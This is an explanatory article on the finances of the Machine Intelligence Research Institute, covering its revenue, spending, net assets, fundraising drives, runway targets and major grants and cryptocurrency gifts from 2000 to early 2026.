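# The finances of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: budgets, reserves and fundraising by year

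## What MIRI received, spent and held each year, from its tax filings and accounts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence smarter than people. According to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It took its present name in 2013. In *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that it had become a public charity and that donations to it were tax-deductible.

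For most of two decades MIRI did mathematical and technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely. In the 2020s it turned to warning the public and advising governments, and it now campaigns against building such AI at all. Its web page for donors reflects the change. In the 2024 copy of *Transparency and Financials*, MIRI called it imperative to "work toward a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs". The 2026 copy keeps the general aim but drops that sentence. MIRI's legal purposes have changed less. One purpose still listed in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024, is to "implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals", if necessary.

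MIRI reports its finances in two sets of documents. Every year it files a Form 990, the public return that US charities file with the tax authority. It also publishes accounts checked by an outside firm, with reviews for 2012 to 2015 and more thorough audits from 2016 on. Both sets follow the calendar year and give MIRI's net assets, which are everything it owns minus everything it owes on 31 December. Some of those assets may be donor-restricted, meaning that the donor allows MIRI to spend them only for a stated purpose or after a stated date.

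In its posts, MIRI more often writes about reserves (money in hand to pay for future work) and runway (how long the reserves would last at a given rate of spending). Reserves are close to net assets but not identical. MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million at the end of 2024, but its *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) puts the financial assets available for general spending within a year at $8.7 million, mainly because donor restrictions covered $6.3 million.

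### The first decade

MIRI lists a Form 990 for every year since 2000, but the early ones are scans. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, has no extracted figures for 2001 to 2009, so comparable yearly totals begin with 2010.

In the essay *SIAI* (2011), named for the institute's old initials, a prospective donor went through its tax returns for 2002 to 2009 by hand, but had no data for 2000 or 2001. The institute had little money at first, ending 2004 with about $32,000, and in its early years it spent part of its money on research grants to Yudkowsky. Giving rose markedly from 2006 as a few large donors arrived. Three of them, including the investor Peter Thiel, gave a total of $323,000 in 2007. The essay reports a surplus in every year except 2008, and a theft of $118,803 in 2009 that the institute had disclosed on its return.

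The theft took about two fifths of what MIRI would otherwise have had at the start of 2010. Its net assets then were roughly $170,000, calculated by subtracting the 2010 surplus from net assets at the end of that year. According to the essay, the balance was too small to pay for a year of operations. The 2010 return supports this, as it shows net assets of $439,831 and expenses of $644,669.

### The series from 2010 to 2025

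The figures up to 2024 come from the Form 990 data that ProPublica publishes. The last row comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, which follows slightly different rules.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets, 31 December |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 |
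| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 |
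| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 |
| 2025 (audit) | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 |

A good part of the revenue in the first three rows came from the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that the institute ran. *SIAI* identifies the Summit as the source of all the program revenue in the returns. Program revenue was $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. It fell to $1,203 in 2013, after Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education business, took over the Summit at the end of 2012.

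The returns also show gains of $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013 from selling assets. The timing fits the sale of the Summit, but the extracted data do not identify the assets, and the gains may include other sales. Spending almost halved in 2013. If the conference cost about as much as it brought in, as the essay roughly found for earlier years, no longer running it explains about half of that fall.

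MIRI then stayed a one-to-two-million-dollar organisation until 2017, when revenue more than doubled to $5.9 million, nearly all of it gifts and grants. It saved most of the new money in 2017 and 2018, and did not spend more than it took in until 2019. The two salary lines that ProPublica extracts rose from a total of $1.2 million in 2017 to $4.1 million in 2020, which accounts for a little over half of the growth in spending. Expenses peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, and at that rate MIRI's year-end net assets would have lasted about fifteen months.

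MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions in 2021, most of it from a few very large cryptocurrency gifts. (Contributions exceeded total revenue that year because MIRI booked a loss of $495,133 on selling assets.) Spending fell to $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2022, even though MIRI had more money than ever. The 2022 return, as reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research*, hints at the reason. It states that the research team carried on with its existing agendas "while research leadership searched for new promising research directions".

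Contributions dropped to $1.6 million in 2022 and kept falling, to $596,000 in 2024. Meanwhile, spending recovered and reached $7.66 million in 2025, just below the 2020 record, without adjusting for inflation.

### Why the filings and the audits disagree

MIRI's tax filing and accounts give different figures for its 2022 revenue, and neither is a mistake. The Form 990 reports $1,906,891. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024), which includes the 2022 results for comparison, reports minus $490,936.

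Most of the difference is an unrealized loss. MIRI holds much of its money in shares, and their market value fell by $2,430,345 during 2022. Auditors count such a change as negative revenue in the year it happens, while a Form 990 leaves it out of revenue until the shares are sold. The rest of the difference comes from office space in Berkeley that MIRI used free of charge. The auditors valued this at $32,530 and recorded it as both a gift and an expense, while the tax return leaves it out of both revenue and expenses.

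| Revenue for 2022 | |
|---|---:|
| In the audit | −$490,936 |
| Add back the unrealised loss on investments | +$2,430,345 |
| Take out the donated office space | −$32,530 |
| Unexplained remainder | +$12 |
| In the Form 990 | $1,906,891 |

Expenses were $5,361,805 in the audit and $5,329,275 in the tax return, and the $32,530 difference is the value of the office. Net assets are the same in both because the tax return includes the change in share prices in a separate reconciliation.

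As a result, revenue minus expenses in the main table does not equal the change in net assets in most years. For 2022, the filing shows a deficit of $3.4 million, while net assets fell by $5.9 million. Subtracting the surplus or deficit from the change in net assets gives a rough estimate of the paper gains and losses in earlier years, although other adjustments may be mixed in: about +$0.7 million in 2017, −$0.8 million in 2018, +$1.0 million in 2019, +$0.8 million in 2020 and +$1.3 million in 2021. The filing is the better guide to what donors gave, and the audit is the better guide to whether MIRI ended a year richer or poorer.

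The audits and tax filings also differ slightly because they treat investment fees differently. The audit for 2023 originally gave expenses of $7,100,262. A year later, MIRI restated them as $7,076,706 after moving $23,556 of investment fees out of expenses and subtracting them from investment income. Form 990 still counts such fees as an expense. Under its rules, the table's 2025 row would show roughly $4.3 million of revenue and $7.68 million of expenses, and 2020 would remain the year of highest spending by about $35,000.

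Until the end of 2024, MIRI recorded donated cryptocurrency at its value on the day of the gift, so its accounts did not show a rise in price until it sold the coins. From 2025 the accounts use market value. The change added $201,261 to net assets on 1 January 2025, presumably nearly all of it from Stellar lumens previously recorded at $126,085.

### How MIRI used the 2021 money

MIRI's net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. Over those four years it spent $26.6 million, according to its audits. New gifts and grants brought in $5.7 million, about a fifth of the spending. Investments added a net $2.6 million, and other sources, including book income, the free office and the change in the crypto rule, added about $1 million. MIRI covered the remaining $17.2 million, or 65 percent of its spending, from assets it already had.

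The investment result swung widely from year to year:

| Year | Unrealised gain or loss | Realised gain | Dividends and interest | Fees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | −$2,430,345 | $0 | $292,715 | in expenses | −$2,137,630 |
| 2023 | $910,574 | $287,692 | $363,773 | −$23,556 | $1,538,483 |
| 2024 | $558,102 | $274,404 | $619,340 | −$27,580 | $1,424,266 |
| 2025 | $410,584 | $1,062,044 | $340,691 | −$25,168 | $1,788,151 |

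In both 2023 and 2024 MIRI earned more from its portfolio than from its donors. It ran its cash down from $13.7 million at the end of 2022 to $2.2 million at the end of 2024. The large realised gain of 2025 came from selling $5.7 million of investments that year, and much of the proceeds went to running costs. MIRI classes its whole portfolio at the end of 2025 as equity securities, worth $9.3 million or about three quarters of net assets. Another stock market year like 2022, when the paper loss came to a fifth of the opening portfolio, would cost it close to $2 million.

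Donors restricted part of MIRI's money for most of this period, but MIRI could still have spent faster. At the end of each year from 2021 to 2024, its unrestricted net assets alone exceeded the next year's expenses. Donor restrictions covered $14.0 million of the $29.6 million it held at the end of 2021. Judging by the following year's breakdown, nearly all of that was money MIRI couldn't use until a set date. MIRI could release $2.5 million of it in 2023 and the same amount in 2024, and the remaining $6.1 million became available in 2025. That release raised unrestricted net assets from $9.0 million to $12.2 million in 2025, even though MIRI spent $3.1 million more than it took in that year.

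Gifts and grants came to $1.2 million in 2023, of which $921,000 was restricted, and $596,000 in 2024, of which $310,000 was restricted. Movements between funds suggest that practically all of the restricted money was for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI whose money MIRI holds. This left less than $300,000 a year for MIRI's general work, when it was spending more than $6 million a year. Unrestricted gifts and grants rose to $1.9 million in 2025.

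### From research to outreach

The audits divide expenses by function, and here the change of mission shows up in dollars.

| Year | Research | Outreach | Management and general | Fundraising |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | $3,579,503 | $193,521 | $1,454,192 | $134,589 |
| 2023 | $5,098,504 | $948,460 | $871,300 | $158,442 |
| 2024 | $3,249,353 | $1,758,514 | $1,450,823 | $22,430 |
| 2025 | $1,759,293 | $3,804,017 | $2,006,109 | $86,223 |

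Outreach rose from under 4 percent of spending in 2022 to half in 2025, while research fell from two thirds to less than a quarter. The direction of these changes is clear, but the second digit of any of these figures is not very reliable, because management divides costs between the categories using estimates of how staff spend their time. For example, MIRI charged $220,364 of rent to research in 2023 and only $37,849 in 2024, which accounts for about a tenth of that year's fall in research spending.

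If anything, the table understates the change, because by 2024 some of the spending counted as research was paying for policy work. The 2022 return describes a core team pursuing its own agendas and a new group working on machine learning. In the 2024 return, MIRI describes research "in service of AI governance goals", and the publications it lists concern the limits of AI evaluations and ways to verify international agreements on AI development.

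Between 2024 and 2025, research spending fell by $1.5 million, with lower spending on salaries accounting for more than two thirds of the drop. Outreach spending grew by $2.0 million, of which salaries made up only $436,000. Most of the increase went to outside contractors and advertising. Outreach spending on contractors rose from about $101,000 to $989,000, and advertising across the whole organisation rose from $250 to $350,309. MIRI's total wage bill fell from $4.3 million to $3.9 million.

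Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593 in 2025, up from $6,272. The obvious source is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published that September, although MIRI doesn't name the book in its accounts. The income barely exceeds the advertising bill, and if much of the contractors' work also went into promoting the book, MIRI lost money on it, though it may still have been a cheap way to reach the public.

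Management costs also rose in 2025, by $555,000, partly because of the office. MIRI had free space in 2023, then took on a lease in 2024 and fitted out the premises for $281,572. Rent and occupancy costs have since reached $483,304 a year. MIRI recovers about half of that by sharing the space, which earned it $243,975 in 2025.

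## Fundraiser targets, results and runway, from MIRI's own posts

MIRI ran at least one public fundraiser a year from 2010 to 2019, then none until December 2025. Many of these fundraisers had a match, in which a large donor promised to give in proportion to what others gave. Targets and totals in the table include the matching money, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Drive | Target | Raised | Of which match | Donors |
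|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 Dec 2005 – 19 Feb 2006 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | – |
| To 28 Feb 2010 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | – |
| 21 Dec 2010 – 20 Jan 2011 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 | – |
| 22 Jul – 31 Aug 2011 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 | – |
| 27 Dec 2011 – 20 Feb 2012 | $100,000 | $143,049 | – | 101 |
| To 31 Jul 2012 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | – |
| 6 Dec 2012 – 20 Jan 2013 | $230,000 | $230,000 | $115,000 | – |
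| To 15 Aug 2013 | $400,000 | $400,000 | – | – |
| To 15 Jan 2014 | the full match | about $430,000 (estimate) | $250,000 | – |
| 21 Jul – 15 Aug 2014 | $400,000 | over $400,000 | $200,000 | 116 |
| 1 Dec 2014 – 10 Jan 2015 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 83 |
| Jul – Aug 2015 | five, from $250,000 to $6M | $631,957 | none | 263 |
| Dec 2015 | – | $351,298 | – | 175 |
| 16 Sep – 31 Oct 2016 | $750,000, $1M, $1.25M | $589,248 | – | 251 |
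| 1 – 31 Dec 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25M | $2,504,625 | $300,000 | 358 |
| 26 Nov – 31 Dec 2018 | $500,000, $1.2M | $951,817 | about $350,000 | 348 |
| Dec 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | $45,915 | over 259 |
| Dec 2025 | $6M (stretch $10M) | $3,402,437 | $1,600,000 | about 350 |

### The matching drives

The earliest drive in the table comes from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which records that Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 and that donors used the full amount. liveforever.club's *Thiel Foundation* mentions another drive in May 2007, with $400,000 of matching money, half of it Thiel's, but gives no result. MIRI's own posts about its drives begin in 2010. On the last day of that winter's drive, Khan (2010) relayed in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* that it was still $11,840 short. The next day, MIRI announced in *2010 Singularity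 Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) that donors had given the remaining amount.

For the next five years MIRI usually ran one drive in summer and one in winter. A few wealthy supporters put up a sum, and other donors had a month or two to match it. The Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans backed the drive in *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010), and MIRI (2011) reported that donors had matched the full amount. *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) introduced another matching drive, which donors completed two days early, according to *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success* (2011). *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) reported that donors beat a goal of $100,000 by 43 percent. MIRI reported full matches again in its *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) and in *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013).

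Every drive in the table up to early 2015 reached its target. *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reports that MIRI was $555 short with a few hours left in that summer's drive, and that one donor gave exactly that amount.

The total for the following winter has to be estimated. Thiel matched ordinary gifts one to one, but MIRI (2013) announced that he would pay three dollars for each dollar from people giving $5,000 or more for the first time. Donors could therefore have used up his $250,000 by giving anywhere from $83,000 to $250,000. In *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), MIRI put its average winter result over the previous five years at $250,000. If that average covers this winter and the other four in the table, this drive raised about $430,000.

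MIRI did not always raise as much as it wanted, despite its record of full matches. *2013 in Review* (2014) gives a fundraising target of $1.7 million for 2014, but MIRI's tax return for that year shows revenue of $1.1 million. *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) reports that the summer drive raised a little over $400,000. For the winter, MIRI sought only $100,000 to match, partly because it had already raised more than usual that year, according to *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014).

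### From a year of runway to eighteen months

Soares (2015), who had just become executive director, dropped matching and asked the usual matching donors to give directly. He also replaced the single target with five, each tied to a plan. With $250,000, MIRI could hire one to three more researchers and still have twelve months of runway. With $500,000, it could grow to ten researchers, and with $6 million, it could start a second research team with a different approach. MIRI raised $631,957, passing the second target but falling far short of the third of the five.

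MIRI (2016) projected a 2017 budget of $2 million to $2.2 million, at which it had about 14 months of runway. It expected the fundraiser to bring in four fifths of its non-grant donations. The lowest target, $750,000, would let it grow cautiously, while $1.25 million would let it hire faster than planned with no real risk of dropping below a year of runway. MIRI missed the lowest target by $160,000, but donors made up the difference in November and December.

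By the end of 2017 MIRI had grown and wanted 18 months of runway. MIRI (2017) expected to have about nine months at the start of 2019 if it grew as planned, counting only its reserves and a grant instalment due in 2018. MIRI did not fully explain how it calculated its fundraising targets, but its assumptions come close to reproducing the middle one. At the $3.5 million budget it forecast for 2019, the other nine months would cost $2.63 million. MIRI assumed that a third of the donations it received before 2019 would come during the fundraiser then under way. A third of $2.63 million is $875,000, compared with the published target of $850,000.

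The result was twice the highest target. As MIRI reported in *Fundraising success* (2018), 66 percent of the money came in cryptocurrency, after a boom in prices, and a single gift near the end was worth $763,970. (MIRI gives 358 donors in that post but 341 in its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018).)

MIRI (2018) used a different rule, aiming to raise enough each year to cover the next year's ordinary budget. It had taken in $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or $5.5 million if it grew quickly, so its two targets were $500,000 and $1.2 million. These left out the cost of moving to new offices, which MIRI expected to be large.

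The total fell between the two targets. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) puts it at $951,817, although MIRI cited $947,000 a year later. Matching supplied 37 percent and holders of cryptocurrency only 6 percent. A drive run by professional poker players added $229,000, and employers added more than $62,000. Facebook also offered $7 million to charities one morning, and the money ran out in 16 seconds. In that time, 11 MIRI donors made 20 donations and secured $40,072.

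In 2019 MIRI again based its fundraising target on runway. MIRI (2019) expected to spend $6.8 million in 2020 and sought $1 million from donors, which would give it reserves for 15 to 18 months. It raised $601,120. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) lists eight possible reasons for the shortfall, without ranking them. They include the lower value of cryptocurrency compared with 2017 and the concerns of several donors, who objected to MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private or felt unable to judge the work without publications. MIRI also noted that one to four large donors tend to determine how much a fundraiser brings in, and that nobody gave more than $100,000 to this one.

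Fewer matching offers, another reason MIRI listed, account for most of the drop from 2018. Excluding employer matches, matching added about $290,000 in 2018 and $45,915 in 2019, a difference equal to about 70 percent of the fall in the total. Donors' own giving also declined, but by much less than the total.

MIRI also came to rely less on fundraisers. Its two drives in 2015 brought in 59 percent of the revenue on its tax return for that year. The share fell to 42 percent in 2017, 17 percent in 2018 and 13 percent in 2019.

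### Five years without a fundraiser

According to Timelines, MIRI said in its November 2020 newsletter that it would not run a formal fundraiser that year, though it still took part in matching events. The large gifts and grants of 2020 and 2021 then removed the need for one, and lower spending in 2021 and 2022 made the money last longer.

MIRI had planned to resume fundraising in 2024, but found that it had just over two years of reserves, more than it usually had when it ran a fundraiser (MIRI 2024). It attributed this to stock market gains and lower spending than expected. The second reason did not hold up, because MIRI spent $6.5 million in 2024 after forecasting $5.6 million. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were enough for about 23 months, based on actual spending for 2025 and the budget for 2026. This was still close to its goal, so skipping the fundraiser was defensible on financial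 grounds. But it meant that MIRI went another year without learning whether the donors who had supported its research would also pay for public campaigning.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI (2025) set a fundraising target of $6 million. Added to the $10 million it expected to have left at the end of December, this would give it $16 million in reserves, or two years of its median 2026 budget of $8 million, which included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff. MIRI wanted two years of reserves so that it could hire people and start long projects without constantly having to raise money. The stretch target of $10 million would have brought reserves to $20 million, enough for two years at the upper end of its budget projections, about $10 million a year. MIRI warned donors not to count on income from the book, because producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

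The gap came entirely from the longer runway. Under the 12-month rule of 2015, MIRI would have needed $8 million, and it already had more. Under the 18-month rule of 2017, it would have needed to raise $2 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million that donors gave by 31 December, and MIRI would not receive any unmatched part of the grant. That left $4.4 million of the target for donors to give. The most they had given in one MIRI fundraiser, excluding matching money, was $2.2 million in 2017.

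According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $514,853 before 25 December, less than a third of what MIRI needed to secure the full match. They gave $1,287,584 from then on, 71 percent of the final total, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough for the full match. Late cheques, employer matches and other payments that belonged to December raised the total to $1,802,437.

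With the match, the total was $3,402,437, or 57 percent of the target. MIRI also gives the total as $3,409,437 in the same post, but the donations and the match add up to the lower number.

About 350 people gave. MIRI counts 155 returning donors, who gave 62 percent of the money, and 195 new ones, who gave 38 percent. That averages roughly $7,200 per returning donor and $3,500 per new one. More than half of the donors were new, which is encouraging for an organisation that had changed its mission and didn't know who would fund the new one. But there were only about as many donors as in 2017 and 2018, even though the book had reached a much larger audience.

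MIRI was cautious in explaining the shortfall, noting that it had not run a fundraiser for six years and that its strategy and the world had changed since. It added that cryptocurrency prices had fallen in late 2025, which may have discouraged donors who had given generously in earlier booms. The results of 2017 and 2018 make this plausible. But MIRI had based the target on its budget, and reaching it would have required donors to give twice as much as they had in its best previous fundraiser.

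MIRI calls its 2025 fundraiser its largest ever. That is true of the total, which was 36 percent higher than in 2017 before adjusting for inflation. Excluding matching money, donors gave 18 percent less in 2025 ($1.80 million) than in 2017 ($2.20 million). Counting the match is fair, because MIRI would have lost it without the donors, but nearly half of the record total came from one grantmaker.

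Two large gifts in early 2026 more than covered the $2.6 million shortfall. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, and the gifts removed the pressure to do so. As of 18 September 2026, MIRI's list of posts showed no new fundraiser, but recent ones have started in late November or December.

### Where the 2025 money appears in the accounts

MIRI's audited accounts for 2025 don't clearly reflect the December fundraiser. They record about $1.47 million of contributions and $0.82 million of grants for the whole year. The total of $2.29 million is about $1.1 million less than the fundraiser alone raised.

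Timing should not cause such a large gap. MIRI assigned the late donations to December under accrual accounting, which records income when it is due rather than when the cash arrives. Under the same rules, a matching grant normally becomes income once donors have met its conditions, which they did by the deadline. Yet contributions for the year are $0.33 million below the fundraiser's donations, and grants are about half the size of the match. MIRI may have recorded part of the match in 2026, or classified some donations differently. The accounts don't link either line to the fundraiser, so they don't show when MIRI recorded the match or where it recorded the remaining donations.

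### Runway and spending forecasts

MIRI usually gives its runway in years. Converted to months, the figures in its posts are:

| Date of post | Runway stated | Runway wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | – | 12 months |
| January 2016 | more than 12 months | – |
| September 2016 | about 14 months | at least 12 months |
| December 2017 | about 9 months at the start of 2019, before new gifts | 18 months |
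| November 2018 | about 18 months | – |
| December 2019 | 15 to 18 months if it raised $1M | 15 to 18 months |
| Early 2020 | 14 to 17 months | – |
| Late 2024 | just over 24 months | at least 24 months |
| December 2025 | 15 months before new gifts ($10M at $8M a year) | at least 24 months |

MIRI had mentioned a two-year runway before 2024. In 2016 it wrote that it would probably stop growing once it had 13 to 17 researchers and could maintain a runway of that length.

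Runway estimates depend on spending forecasts, and MIRI's forecasts have mostly been too low. The results below come from its tax returns, except for the audited figure for 2025.

| Year | Forecast about a year ahead | Forecast near the end of the year | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $2M–$2.2M | $1.9M | $2.12M |
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $4.4M–$5.5M | about $6M | $6.05M |
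| 2020 | $6.4M–$7.4M | – | $7.72M |
| 2024 | – | $5.6M | $6.51M |
| 2025 | $6.5M–$7M | $7.1M | $7.66M |

From 2018 on, spending exceeded every forecast in the table, even the top of the range. The 2018 overrun was largely deliberate. After the windfall of 2017, MIRI spent more on recruitment workshops and raised some salaries, which staff had earlier kept low to save it money. The 2024 and 2025 overruns are harder to explain, because MIRI made its last forecast for each year when that year was almost over. Part of the difference may come from what MIRI counted. It left money for AI Impacts out of its 2018 fundraising figures, and if it did the same in its later budgets, the accounts would show higher spending than the forecasts.

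MIRI's forecasts of its reserves were more accurate. It expected $16 million at the end of 2024 and had net assets of $15.2 million, a gap slightly smaller than that year's overspending. For the end of 2025 it forecast $10 million without new donations, and net assets came to $12.4 million. The fundraiser explains much of the difference but probably not all of it. Even if all the gifts and grants recorded for 2025 had arrived in December, adding them to the forecast and subtracting the extra spending would give only $11.7 million. The rest may come from investment gains, or from the difference between net assets and reserves.

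## Large grants and cryptocurrency gifts, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, most of MIRI's money has come from a few large grants and gifts. The grants came mostly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the foundation Good Ventures. Most of the large gifts came from people who had invested in or built cryptocurrencies. The table lists the main grants and gifts, with the amounts MIRI and its funders announced.

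| Date | Donor | Amount | Form and conditions |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Aug 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | Grant for one year |
| May 2017 | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01M | Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network |
| Oct 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 | Grant over three years |
| Dec 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | $763,970 | Ether |
| Dec 2017 | Christian Calderon | $367,575 | Cryptocurrency |
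| By Sep 2018 | Second anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.02M | Through a fund for Canadian donors |
| Feb 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 | Grant over two years, including a later top-up |
| Feb 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 | Grant over two years |
| May 2021 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $15,592,829 | 3,001 MKR tokens, with a yearly spending limit |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | $4,378,159 | 1,050 ether |
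| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2.9M | No form or conditions announced |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10M | No form or conditions announced |

### The Open Philanthropy grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 (Good Ventures, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2016) as a compromise. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. Its technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed recent MIRI work and found most of it technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy still made the smaller grant, partly because it doubted its own ability to judge such unusual research, and partly to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals. The grant also compensated MIRI's staff for the time they had put into the review.

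During that review Soares said he would stop spending extra time on fundraising once MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. MIRI reached both by the end of 2018, when its net assets were $8.9 million and its yearly spending was $3.7 million. By then it planned to spend far more, and it kept raising money.

Open Philanthropy had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research. It changed its mind sooner than expected, after a machine learning researcher it rated highly wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but in October 2017 it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years and said it now aimed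 to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

MIRI then grew faster than the grants. MIRI (2019) put Open Philanthropy's total support at $1.4 million for 2018, including $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work, and at about $2.31 million for 2019. Each figure was about 38 percent of MIRI's spending that year. The 2019 figure includes half of a new two-year grant, originally $2,112,500. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the funder added $540,000 to that grant in November 2019. If MIRI received it all that year, the share for 2019 rises to 47 percent.

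From 2019 on, a committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of the grants by averaging its members' votes. In 2020 it set a grant of $7,703,750. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. That was also roughly 60 percent of what MIRI actually spent over the two years.

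Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives the foundation's share of that grant as $6,243,750. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was to provide the other $1.46 million. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo and found the money elsewhere, so MIRI lost no funding.

These grants and the retraining money total $14,756,250. The October 2025 copy of MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $14,758,050 from Open Philanthropy, only $1,800 more, so Open Philanthropy had made no other sizeable grant by then. MIRI therefore lost its largest regular funder after 2021, and with it about $4.4 million a year.

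### Cryptocurrency gifts before 2021

Before any of these grants, Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system, gave MIRI about $500,000 in XRP, Ripple's currency, according to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*. It was MIRI's largest contribution up to then, and MIRI did not plan to convert it all into dollars at once.

MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced the next large gift, an unexpected $1.01 million from an Ethereum investor on 30 May 2017, which set a new record. That December's fundraiser brought in about $1.65 million of cryptocurrency. MIRI names three of the donors: Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum; Calderon; and Marius van Voorden, who gave $59,251. Their gifts, together with $300,000 in cryptocurrency matching funds from a group of poker players, made up 90 percent of that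 $1.65 million.

In 2018, MIRI received $1.02 million from a donor in Canada whom MIRI (2018) called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", more than it raised in the whole winter fundraiser later that year. Cryptocurrency contributed little to that fundraiser, which came after prices had fallen.

### The two gifts of May 2021

In May 2021 MIRI received more in two gifts than Open Philanthropy had given it in five years. An anonymous supporter gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in MakerDAO, which runs a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady price. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. Vitalik Buterin then gave 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The two gifts total $19,970,988, about 77 percent of the $25.8 million in contributions on that year's tax return. If half of Open Philanthropy's 2020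 grant also counted as income in 2021, Open Philanthropy and these two donors supplied more than 90 percent of the year's contributions.

MIRI has given conflicting accounts of who donated the tokens. Its 2021 announcement identified the donor as the person who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. Its current *Transparency and Financials* page, like the 2024 copy, lists one anonymous Ethereum investor "in 2018 and 2021" and a different one in 2017, which would make the donor the Canadian. The announcement dates from the time of the gift and gives a precise amount for the earlier one, but the later list explicitly separates the two people, so it probably doesn't just have the year wrong. Either way, the donor's total is about $16.6 million, more than any other donor has given.

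### How the spending limit worked

The donor of the tokens limited MIRI to spending $2.5 million of the gift per calendar year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant, but it held all the money from the start and counted the whole gift as income in 2021.

The table shows how the limit appears in the accounts. The second column comes from the terms of the gift, and the other columns come from MIRI's audits, except for the 2026 budget.

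| 31 December | Gift still locked | All donor-restricted net assets | Unrestricted net assets | Expenses in the next year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | $13.1M | $14.0M | $15.6M | $5.4M |
| 2022 | $10.6M | $11.6M | $12.2M | $7.1M |
| 2023 | $8.1M | $9.0M | $10.7M | $6.5M |
| 2024 | $5.6M | $6.3M | $9.0M | $7.7M |
| 2025 | $0 | $0.2M | $12.2M | $8M (budget) |

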